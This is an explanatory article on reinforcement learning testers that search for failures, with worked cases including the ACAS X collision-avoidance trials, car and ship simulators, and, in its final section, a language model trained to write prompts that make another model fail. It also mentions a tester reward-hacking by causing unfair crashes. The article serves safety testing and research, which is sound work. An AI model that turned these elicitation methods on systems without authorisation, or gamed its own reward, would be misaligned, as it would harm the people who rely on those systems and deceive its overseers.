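# Reinforcement Learning for Finding Failures in Safety Testing

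## What changes when the reward is for failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers mostly use it to build competent systems, such as a robot that walks, a car that keeps its lane, or a program that wins at Go. Safety researchers also use it to find failures in existing systems. They place a system in a simulator or a conversation and train a second program that scores points when the system fails. Developers can then study and fix these failures, ideally ones that nobody had thought to look for, before the system goes into use. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and other researchers have applied it to cars, robots, game-playing programs and language models.

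### The learning loop

The basic vocabulary is small. An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state. A *reward* function assigns a number to what just happened. The rule by which the agent gets from state to action is its *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network, and one run from a starting state to an end state is an *episode*. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode:

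V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s and a are the states and actions at each step, and E is an average over everything random. The agent learns without being shown the right action. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that tended to be followed by more reward.

### Two cars on a highway

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives a small driving example in which two cars share a two-lane highway in a simple two-dimensional simulator. A controller drives the first car, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maintain a high speed and avoid collisions. Its state consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of each car along two axes. An episode lasts forty steps unless a crash ends it early.

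The second car runs on the same loop. Its policy receives the same eight numbers and picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The only difference is the reward, which the second car earns when the first one crashes.

The first car is the *system under test*, the thing whose failures the researchers want to find. The second car is the *tester*, which papers in different fields also call the adversary, attacker, red-teamer or investigator. The crash is the *failure event*, an outcome the researchers defined in advance as unacceptable. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may control. Here the disturbances are the second car's manoeuvres, but they need not be physical. In the crosswalk simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the tester sets a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the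 car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. In tests of a language model, the disturbance is usually the text of a prompt. For the tester, the system under test is part of the environment, and that system's policy normally stays frozen while the tester learns.

The tester's reward in *Dynasto* has two parts. Whenever the gap d between the cars drops below a safe distance d_safe, the tester receives (d_safe − d)/d_safe for that step. If both cars are doing 25 metres per second in the same lane, the safe distance is 10 metres, made up of a fixed minimum of 5 metres and the 5 metres that the following car covers during an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A gap of 6 metres is then worth 0.4 points a step. The second part, given at the end of the episode, is 30 points for a crash that meets certain fairness conditions and a small penalty for a crash that breaks them. Staying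 6 metres away for the whole episode would earn about 16 points, so a fair crash is still worth more.

A tester needs a reward for the failure event itself, because reversing the sign of the first car's reward would mostly lead it to the wrong kind of fault. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. In a reward fault, the agent scores too little, like a driverless car that arrives an hour late. In a functional fault, it enters an unsafe state, like a car that drives through a stop sign, and this may well raise its score because it arrives sooner. A tester with the reversed reward could score well by holding the car up in slow traffic, without causing a functional fault.

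### Why testers search instead of sampling

The obvious alternative to a trained tester is to run the system many times under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. This works well for a system that fails often, but one that rarely fails needs a very large number of runs.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid robot to stay on its feet. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If p is the chance of a fall in one episode, the chance of seeing no falls in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small.

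| Random episodes | Chance of seeing no fall at all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 5% |
| 500,000 | 1% |

Training the robot took a little under 300,000 episodes. A random test of that length would still miss every fall about one time in fifteen, and a test of 10,000 episodes would nearly always find none. If p is the chance of a fall in each episode and N is the number of episodes, setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives N ≈ 3/p, or about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. One fall would not help much in understanding why the robot falls. The number of episodes needed also grows as the system improves, and a robot that fell a tenth as often would need 3.3 million.

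The numbers are worse for cars on real roads. Uesato and colleagues imagine a manufacturer for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it should not release a car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles. A car that crashes at exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of completing a 100-million-mile test without a crash. By the 3/p rule, the manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the car's crash rate is below the limit.

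Random sampling is this slow partly because it does not use the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones. An episode in which the robot staggered and recovered contains a good deal of information about where a fall might lie, but the next episode is still drawn at random. Trying every sequence is also impractical. In the two-car example, five possible actions at each of forty steps give 5⁴⁰ sequences, or about 9 × 10²⁷, from a single starting position.

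A search uses the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, a cost function that measures how safe a run was even when nothing went wrong. For collisions, the common choice is the *miss distance*, the gap between the two parties at their closest approach. A reinforcement learning tester receives such a measure as part of its reward, so it can improve before it has caused any failure. Because the tester deliberately produces untypical episodes, the share that end in a crash does not show how often the car would crash in normal use.

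### Proof and counterexample

Sampling and search both run the system and observe what happens. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings to try to prove that a stated property holds in every possible run. Corso and colleagues give the example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A successful proof establishes the property for the model, which no amount of testing can do.

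Methods that must account for every possible execution struggle with large systems. In their 2020 survey, Corso and colleagues report that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Lee and colleagues observe that engineers therefore tend to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The proof then covers only what they modelled. An automated prover may also fail to find a proof, in which case engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

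*Falsification* is the search for a *counterexample* rather than a proof. In the survey's notation, the goal is to find a sequence of disturbances x such that f(x) ∉ ψ, where f is the simulator that turns disturbances into a run and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the property. One such x refutes the claim that the system always satisfies ψ. This works because the property concerns safety, meaning that some bad event never happens. A claim that something good will eventually happen is harder to refute, because at any moment the good event could still happen later.

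Falsification requires only the ability to run a system, not knowledge of how it works inside, so it can be applied to systems far beyond what verification can handle. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes this as trading formal guarantees for scalability. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one.

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to search for failures. Other methods optimise a whole sequence of disturbances at once, or plan a path through the simulator's states towards a failure. A learned policy has the advantage of reacting to events during a run. The second car can respond when the first changes lane, whereas a sequence fixed in advance would continue unchanged. According to Corso and colleagues, policies also cope better with long episodes and with randomness in the environment. However, they need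 many runs to learn from, and their training can be complicated and brittle.

### What follows from the reversal

The same learning algorithms work with little modification whether the reward is for success or failure. But rewarding failure changes how many answers testers need, how much depends on the reward, and how they should interpret a search that finds no failures.

An engineer training a car to drive needs only one good policy, but a developer testing a faulty car has reason to look for every fault, because any left undiscovered could cause a crash and repairing one may not fix the others. A tester rewarded only for the sum of its rewards has no incentive to search this widely. Once it finds a manoeuvre that reliably causes a crash, it can repeat it in every episode and collect full reward each time. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester that knew the failure probability of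 every starting condition would find a failure fastest by running the worst one repeatedly. Convergence on one or a few kinds of failure is usually called *mode collapse*. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes it as a general drawback of falsification, which tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

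The developer wants *coverage*, the share of the system's distinct failure modes that the test has reached, but a tester can get just as much reward by repeating one pattern of failure. The highway experiments give some idea of how much such a tester can miss. After training their tester, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its crash-causing manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, using a separate search method to choose among them. For the same number of test runs, the combination found 60 to 70% more valid failures than a reinforcement learning tester alone. It found roughly 200 unique failures for each of the two controllers they tested, and these fell into about a dozen recognisable patterns.

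The reward also defines what counts as a failure. A badly written reward therefore produces a misleading list of faults, whereas in ordinary training it produces a badly behaved agent, which people usually notice. If every collision earns the full reward, the easiest way for the testing agent to earn it is to swerve into the other car from a metre away, which shows nothing about the other car's driving. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) notes that methods built to maximise the probability of collision can produce situations that no driver could escape, such as a sudden rear-end impact from a blind spot.

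The fairness conditions in *Dynasto* are meant to exclude such cases by requiring the tester to begin its manoeuvre far enough away that the other car has time to react. Researchers have to choose this distance, and their choice affects the results. The 10-metre safe distance in the earlier example depends on a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. DeepCollision, an older method, used a reaction time of zero for automated cars, which would reduce the distance to 5 metres. If the tester cuts in 7 metres ahead and a crash follows, the tester is at fault if the safe distance is 10 metres, but the car is at fault if it is 5. With language models there is no distance to measure, so a *judge*, which may be a program, another model or a person, has to decide whether an answer was unacceptable, and the tester will learn to elicit whatever answers the judge counts as unacceptable.

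If a random test runs 330,000 episodes without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the robot falls less than once in 110,000 episodes. A tester's search that finds no failures gives no comparable figure, because its episodes are not a fair sample of normal conditions. In ordinary training, a low score means that the agent has not learned the task. A tester's low score may also mean that the system under test is sound, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is true.

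What a tester finds depends partly on its learning algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues tried three, and one consistently did better than the others, so a team that had picked a weaker one would have thought the same car safer. The results also depend on what the tester can control. Theirs could drive one other car on the main stretch of a highway, so however well it learned, it could not have found a fault that appears only when traffic merges from a slip road.

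## Searching for the most likely failure

A tester with enough control over the environment can nearly always cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. But a developer with limited time would rather know which failures are likely. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft, therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

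### A probability for every disturbance

As in the highway example, the tester chooses a disturbance x_t in state s_t at each time step t. The method adds a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance is in each state, which engineers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. For their crosswalk simulation, Koren and colleagues modelled the pedestrian's acceleration with a bell curve centred on zero, so the pedestrian is most likely to keep walking in a straight line at a steady speed and unlikely to sprint suddenly.

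Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. The probability of a whole run is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the objective is:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

subject to s_T being a failure state

For continuous disturbances such as acceleration, p is a probability density, so the product isn't a probability, though it can still rank runs.

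The product starts with the first disturbance, so it leaves out the probability of the starting position. It also ranks single runs rather than kinds of failure. Suppose a rear-end crash can happen in only one way, with probability 0.001, while a side collision can happen in fifty ways, each with probability 0.0002. Side collisions are then ten times as likely overall, but the search returns the rear-end crash.

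### Turning the objective into a reward

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a sum of rewards and has no separate place for a constraint such as "the run must end in failure". Lee and colleagues therefore put both parts of the objective into one reward with three cases:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
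| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

Engineers who have no miss distance can use a large constant for d, at the price of a slower search.

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. For example, if the disturbances in a three-step run have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their product is 0.02. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30, which add up to −3.91, the logarithm of 0.02. Because larger numbers have larger logarithms, the failing run with the highest sum is also the most probable. This only works if every step counts equally. Many reinforcement learning problems use a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, but Lee and colleagues set it to 1.

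All failures earn the same bonus, R_E, regardless of severity, so the more likely of two failing runs scores higher. But if the bonus is too small, a near miss can outscore a failure. Suppose a near miss has a log-likelihood of −2 and a miss distance of 3, and a failure has a log-likelihood of −7. The near miss gets no bonus and scores −2 − 3 = −5, while the failure scores R_E − 7.

| Bonus R_E | Near miss | Failure | Higher score |
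|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −7 | near miss |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | tie |
| 10 | −5 | 3 | failure |

With a bonus below 2, the tester would learn to produce the near miss. The developer would then see that the search had found no failure, even though one was reachable and the algorithm had worked correctly.

In general, the most likely failure has to outscore every run that avoids failure, which means that for each such run

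R_E + d > log p(run without failure) − log p(failure)

Lee and colleagues say that the gap between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large". How large depends partly on the units of d. If the 3 in the example is in metres, the same near miss measured in feet has a miss distance of 9.8 and a score of −11.8, so the failure scores higher even with no bonus. One unit of distance changes the score as much as a factor of e, or about 2.7, in likelihood, and the method does not specify the unit.

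The condition is easy to overlook in the published derivation. Its last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of probabilities but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged, as if the two expressions were interchangeable. They rank failing runs in the same order, but they can rank failures and near misses differently. With the product, the near miss in the example would score e⁻² − 3, or about −2.9, and the failure would score R_E + e⁻⁷, or about R_E + 0.001, so the failure would score higher even with no bonus. But the tester's actual reward contains the logarithms, so the bonus must exceed 2.

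### A search that controls only random numbers

Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as a compiled program. Between calls, the program kept an internal state that the tester could neither read nor set. This is a problem for any search that returns to promising moments and tries something different from there.

The solution was to let the tester control only the simulator's random numbers. A deterministic formula generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, the tester picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). The simulator then returns the likelihood of that step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. The tester does not receive the disturbance or the state. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the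 simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

The search over seeds is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and each branch adds one more seed to the sequence. One iteration goes like this:

1. The search moves down the tree from the start. At a node it has visited N times, it draws a new seed if the node has fewer than kN^α branches. Otherwise it takes the existing seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average score that has followed that seed and n is how often the search has tried it.
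2. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
3. From there it draws seeds at random until the run ends.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for the seeds it chose within the tree.

In the aircraft experiments k was 0.5 and α was 0.85, so a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches. Without this limit the search would never try a seed twice, because there are far too many seeds to try each one once. The square root term raises the value of seeds that have been tried less often. With c = 100, as in the experiments, and a node visited 100 times, a seed that averages −60 over 50 tries gets a value of about −30. A seed that averages −80 over 4 tries gets about 27, so the search tries the second seed next.

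The algorithm returns the seeds of the best run it found, so an engineer can replay the failure exactly. Randomly drawn seeds produce disturbances in proportion to their natural probability, so the search starts from ordinary traffic rather than wild manoeuvres.

However, seeds with nearby numbers do not produce similar disturbances, so a good result with one seed gives no hint about which to try next. Each seed also fixes all the disturbances in a step, so the search cannot change one aircraft's turn without redrawing the other's. Finally, replay requires a system that can restart from the beginning. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) deals with physical components, which cannot be restarted this way because wear is irreversible. Its planner is designed to learn how a part behaves while avoiding catastrophic failure.

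### The aircraft trials

The system under test was a prototype of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). ACAS X was due to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large transport aircraft must carry in the United States and many other countries. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

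The disturbances were the pilots' intended changes in speed, climb and turn, with probabilities taken from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one, and carried on as before during the delay. Instructions covered only climb and descent, so the tester could still turn an aircraft or change its speed. The simulated sensors had no noise.

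The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and from 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 iterations for each. As with any tester's results, these are not collision rates, and Lee and colleagues had also chosen starting positions likely to lead to a conflict. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

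The gap condition was probably not the cause. The miss distance, taken when the aircraft were closest, is at least 100 feet in any run without a near mid-air collision. If the simulator measured it in feet, such a run lost at least 100 points. The densities that Lee and colleagues report for individual failures correspond to log-likelihoods between about −8 and −43, so the penalty would be more than twice as large as any of these.

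Several of the two-aircraft failures resulted from timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb towards it. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot's delay in responding again left too little time to avoid a near collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved a pilot who briefly flew against the instruction before obeying it, or an aircraft that suddenly dived or climbed towards another as they were about to pass.

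The three-aircraft encounters exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. When ACAS X issues an instruction, it also messages nearby aircraft so that two of them don't both climb or both descend. These messages go between pairs, so with three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. They then got the same advice about their climb rate, and as they followed it, they moved closer horizontally without separating vertically.

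The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on a fix. The search still found a real design problem without access to the program's internals.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random runs and keeps the best. They ran both methods on 100 two-aircraft encounters, with equal computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions when given more time, while Monte Carlo found none at any time limit they tried. Step 3 of the tree search draws seeds the same way Monte Carlo does, so the advantage must come from returning to promising sequences. But random sampling is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out other guided searches.

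### Failures in one system but not in another

Some encounters are hopeless for any collision avoidance system, so an aviation authority deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X is interested in those that ACAS X fails to resolve but TCAS would have resolved. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that running both systems on random encounters is an inefficient way to find these, since failures are rare for either system and failures of only one are rarer still.

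Their alternative runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and one with the baseline, and feeds both the same seeds. As long as the two systems behave alike, the simulated pilots do the same things in both copies. Each step earns the sum of the two log-likelihoods, and the terminal rewards depend on both outcomes. With d₁ for the miss distance of the system under test and d₂ for that of the baseline, they add up as follows:

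| Outcome | Terminal rewards |
|---|---|
| Only the system under test fails | R_E + d₂ |
| Both fail | 0 |
| Neither fails | d₂ − d₁ |
| Only the baseline fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The tree search needs no changes, because from its point of view the pair is just another simulator that takes seeds and returns numbers.

This reward makes the gap condition harder to meet because the tester gains from every extra foot by which the baseline's aircraft miss each other, even when they are already safe. Suppose neither system fails, and the aircraft pass at 700 feet under the system under test and 3,000 feet under the baseline. That run ends with 2,300 points. A run in which only the system under test fails, while the baseline's aircraft pass at 600 feet, ends with R_E + 600. Leaving likelihoods aside, the bonus has to exceed 1,700 for the failure to score higher. Differences that large may be rare, though,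 because both copies start from the same position.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each, which made 27,000 runs per direction.

| Search | Near mid-air collisions | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The reported difference is 39% more near collisions for TCAS. That percentage is not very reliable, because up to ten runs come from the same start and several may be variants of one conflict. The number of starting encounters is a better guide, and it favours ACAS X by more than two to one. Conventional simulations also favour ACAS X, which had 17 to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS on three large sets of random encounters.

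The individual runs are more informative than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft flew roughly level while the other turned and climbed at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the same conflict by alerting both pilots earlier.

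TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one nearly head-on encounter, it issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. It then reversed the instructions, and the pilots' delays caused the aircraft to cross twice more before the near collision. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to its original advice. The differential results were part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

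These runs also show how much "most likely" depends on the probability model. The encounter with the fast-climbing, turning aircraft has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, by far the highest that Lee and colleagues report for any failure, but they describe such manoeuvres as very rare in operation. The density covers only what happened after the encounter began, not how often two aircraft get into that starting position. For another encounter, Lee and colleagues doubted that aircraft could reach the starting position at all. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that ACAS X gives pilots well before its first instruction, so the model overstated the chance of a sudden manoeuvre towards another aircraft. A developer still needs someone who knows how pilots fly to review the list of failures.

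### From aircraft to cars

In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Their tester was a neural network that received each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. It output a bell curve, from which the simulator sampled accelerations and sensor errors. A simple driving model controlled the car, aiming for 25 miles per hour and slowing for the nearest pedestrian in the road.

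They also changed the reward. A collision earned 0, and a run without one earned −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The collisions they found had total scores between −1.7 and −161, so a near miss could not outscore them. They replaced the log-likelihood at each step with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from its expected value relative to the usual spread.

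The substitute behaves differently from a true likelihood. Under a bell curve, the log-likelihood of a step falls with the square of M, so two moderately odd steps with M = 1 are more probable than one normal step and one with M = 2. The reward reverses this order because it penalises the two moderate steps by 1.39 points and the single large deviation by 1.10. A tester trained on this reward will favour one sharp jolt over several mild ones, even when the mild ones are more likely under its own model of pedestrians. The deep learning version also used a discount factor of 0.99, so the penalty for an odd movement at the hundredth step was a little over a third of the penalty at the first.

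Koren and colleagues tried three scenes, two with one pedestrian and one with two pedestrians. The scores below are for the best collision found, and a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scene | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
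| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. That is true in two scenes, but the figure is 43% in the scene where the pedestrian is 4 metres away. They also averaged the tree search step counts over 100 searches and then multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Without the multiplication, tree search in the 4-metre scene first found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the deep learning tester needed to finish training.

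Deep learning's advantage in likelihood is more convincing. Tree search could not reduce the sensor errors to zero, because one seed sets every disturbance at once, and many small errors added up over a run. Even after Koren and colleagues removed those errors from the scoring, the collisions tree search found scored −71, −15 and −104, worse than those deep learning found.

The 4-metre scene also revealed a fault in the car, which did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road. A pedestrian who kept walking could therefore be in front of the car before it had time to stop. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car respond to people beyond the kerb as well. They blame the pedestrian in the other two scenes, which raises the question of what collisions should count as failures.

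### The alternative of the lowest robustness

Adaptive stress testing requires p(x | s). Older falsification methods don't, and instead search for the run that violates a safety property by the widest margin. This margin is called *robustness*. If the property is that a car's speed never exceeds 120, the robustness at any moment is 120 minus the speed, and the robustness of the whole run is the lowest value it reaches. It is positive if the car stayed below 120 throughout the run and negative if the car ever exceeded 120.

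In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a tester with this goal. At each step, the tester receives a reward of e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness. The reward is −0.95 when ρ = 3, 0 at the limit (ρ = 0), 1.72 for a violation by 1 (ρ = −1) and 6.39 for a violation by 2 (ρ = −2).

The formula comes from a mathematical obstacle. The robustness of a run is a minimum over time, whereas reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Akazaki and colleagues therefore approximate the minimum by a smooth function of a sum:

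min ρ_k ≈ −log( 1 + Σ (e^(−ρ_k) − 1) )

Minimizing the right-hand side means maximizing the sum, which gives the reward. The approximation is loose because the sum also grows with the duration of a violation. Five steps at ρ = −1 earn 8.59 points, while one step at ρ = −2 and four at ρ = 0 earn only 6.39, even though the second run has the lower robustness. This may matter little in practice, since the procedure stops at the first run that violates the property, which is not necessarily the worst failure.

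They tested it on a simulated automatic transmission, where the tester controls throttle and brake. They compared two reinforcement learning algorithms with two standard optimisers that adjust a whole input sequence at once. Each method had 20 attempts at each of nine properties, with at most 200 simulated runs per attempt. For the property that speed stays below a limit, one learning algorithm found a violation in all 20 attempts and the other in 13, while neither optimiser found one.

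But on two properties about gear changes, one of the optimisers, the cross-entropy method, did better than both learning algorithms. It succeeded in 85% of attempts, against 75% for the better learning algorithm and 5 to 10% for the other. Akazaki and colleagues suspect that gears are the reason for at least one of these results. A gear is either engaged or not, so the robustness gives no indication that the tester is getting closer to a failure.

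The two objectives can lead to different failures in the same system. Suppose a car can scrape a bollard in a run with a log-likelihood of −7, or hit a wall at full speed in a run with a log-likelihood of −20. Adaptive stress testing returns the scrape. A search for the lowest robustness, with robustness measured by the force of impact, returns the wall crash, even if it requires a very unlikely combination of sensor errors. Neither objective multiplies probability by harm, which someone deciding what to repair first would probably want. The most likely failure is a sensible place to start if the probabilities are trustworthy. If they are guesses, the ranking will depend on those guesses, while a margin of violation at least has a clear meaning.

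### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to a wider range of systems. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists several driving simulators and work on autonomous electric ferries, where later studies looked for more varied collisions than the early ones did. Some newer versions keep the learning loop but weaken or drop the likelihood term.

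In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a ship's collision avoidance system. Their tester controls two other ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. An earlier approach let the tester steer the other ship at every moment, which could make that ship chase its target in a way no real crew would.

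The reward keeps the three-part form, with 0 for a failure and a penalty that grows with the final distance. The likelihood term is now only a penalty for abrupt changes of course, and an extra term rewards the ships for heading towards an interception. These changes make the search more likely to find plausible-looking collisions, but the highest-scoring collision is no longer the most probable one under any model of real shipping.

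Sitorus and colleagues also gave up seed replay. Tree search has to start over for each new encounter, and they wanted a tester they could train once and reuse. Their simulator hides much of its state, so they used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Over five training runs, it caused collisions in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations. The same algorithm without memory averaged 65.2%, and its results varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 5.0 points, against 2.2). The difference in averages is too small to show that memory helps find more collisions, though memory may make training steadier. Training used the same 100 situations, so the results don't show how well the tester would do in unfamiliar traffic.

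The trained tester was only partly reusable. The ship under test avoided collisions by turning to starboard, and when Sitorus and colleagues changed it to turn to port, the tester's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Someone who had used the old tester to compare the two versions might have concluded that turning to port was far safer. After another 10 million training steps, switching at random between the two versions, the tester caused collisions in 55% of situations for either one. Each training run had taken about five days on 64 processor cores, so a developer who changes the system often would need a lot of computing time for retraining.

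Language models that act as planners are a newer target. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) had models drive a simulated car from written descriptions of the traffic, and also tested them on moon landing and robot navigation. In the driving test, they froze the simulation at one moment and used a tree search to alter the description. The search could remove any of four kinds of sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the order of the details, take away worked examples, or tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. These options give 240 prompts for a single moment. Trying each one five times for 20 moments would take 24,000 model responses, which they estimate could cost more than $100.

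The search rewards each change by how much it increases a measure of undesirable behaviour. In one version, the measure is how much the model's decisions vary over repeated samples of the same prompt. If it rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.7, the two steps earn 0.2 and 0.5. The rewards along a path add up to the final value, so the search looks for the prompt with the highest final value, regardless of how likely that prompt is. A prompt with three sensors missing at once is scored the same way as one with a single common fault. Chakraborty and colleagues note that adding a penalty for removing sensors that seldom fail could bring back part of the original objective. To set the penalty properly, engineers would need to know how often each sensor fails.

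## Training one language model to make another fail

Chakraborty and colleagues could search their prompts with a tree because they had narrowed the choice to 240 versions of one description. Most tests of language models have no such short list, because a user can type anything. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Researchers therefore usually choose a second language model as the tester, because it already writes sensible text, and use reinforcement learning to train it to write more prompts that make the model being tested fail.

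### One training step

Suppose the goal is to get a chatbot to support the misconception that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained testers on goals of this kind. A typical training step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a goal from a list and gives it to the tester. Researchers write such lists by hand, take them from public benchmarks or have another model generate them.
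2. The tester writes several separate prompts for that goal, say four.
3. The system under test answers each prompt. It sees only the prompt, not the goal, and it stays frozen.
4. A judge scores each answer, for example 1 if it supports the misconception and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the tester so that it becomes more likely to write the high-scoring prompts and less likely to write the low-scoring ones.

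The program then draws another goal and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

In terms of the highway example, the state is the goal plus the text so far, each token is an action, and the exchange is one episode. The second car saw how the first one reacted after every manoeuvre, but a tester that writes a single prompt sees no reaction until it has finished, and then gets one score for the whole text. If the prompt has 50 tokens, the score doesn't show which of them mattered, so the algorithm usually gives them all the same credit or blame. Some testers instead hold a conversation over several turns, so they can respond to the answers.

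### The objective

A common way to write down the tester's task is:

maximise E[ J(g, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here g is the goal, y is the answer from the system under test, and J is the judge's score. π is the tester's policy, and π₀ is the language model that its training started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's output distribution has moved from π₀'s. It is the average of log π(x | g) − log π₀(x | g) over prompts x that the tester writes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

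For example, suppose the tester is 100 times as likely as the original model to write a certain prompt. That prompt's term in the average is log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points, nearly half the reward for a success. Without this *KL penalty*, the tester could drift into writing gibberish that happens to get a high score.

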